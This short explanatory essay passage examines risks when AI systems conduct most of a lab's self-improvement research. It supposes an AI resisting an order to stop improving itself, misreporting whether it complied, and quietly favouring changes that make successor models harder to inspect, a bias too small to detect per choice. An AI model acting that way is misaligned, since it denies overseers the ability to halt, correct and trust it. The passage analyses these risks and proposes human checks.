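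Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect an AI with long-term goals to oppose an order to stop improving itself, since stopping would deprive it of abilities it could use later. An AI that feared its successor would not keep its goals might welcome the order instead. Either way, engineers could no longer predict what would happen from the company's wishes alone. The AI's preference would matter little while people did most of the work, because the process would stop when they did. If AI systems ran the laboratory's computers and conducted nearly all of its research, people would depend on those systems both to carry out the order and to report truthfully whether they had.

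An AI's preferences could also matter when everyone wants progress to continue. A company might ask for a more capable model and leave an AI to choose among thousands of possible changes. Suppose two changes raise the model's test score equally, but one makes its reasoning easier for people to check and the other makes it harder. Both changes satisfy the company's request, so a slight preference could determine which one the AI chooses.

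Such a preference would be difficult to detect. In 50 such choices, an AI with no preference would choose the less transparent change about 25 times, while one with a slight bias might choose it 30 times, a difference that a reviewer could easily attribute to chance. Because each choice would shape the successor that makes the next choices, a bias too small to notice in one generation could become large over many. People could reduce the danger by stating what they want besides ability, testing for it separately, and making the final choice themselves. These measures take time, so a company racing to improve its models will be tempted to skip them.
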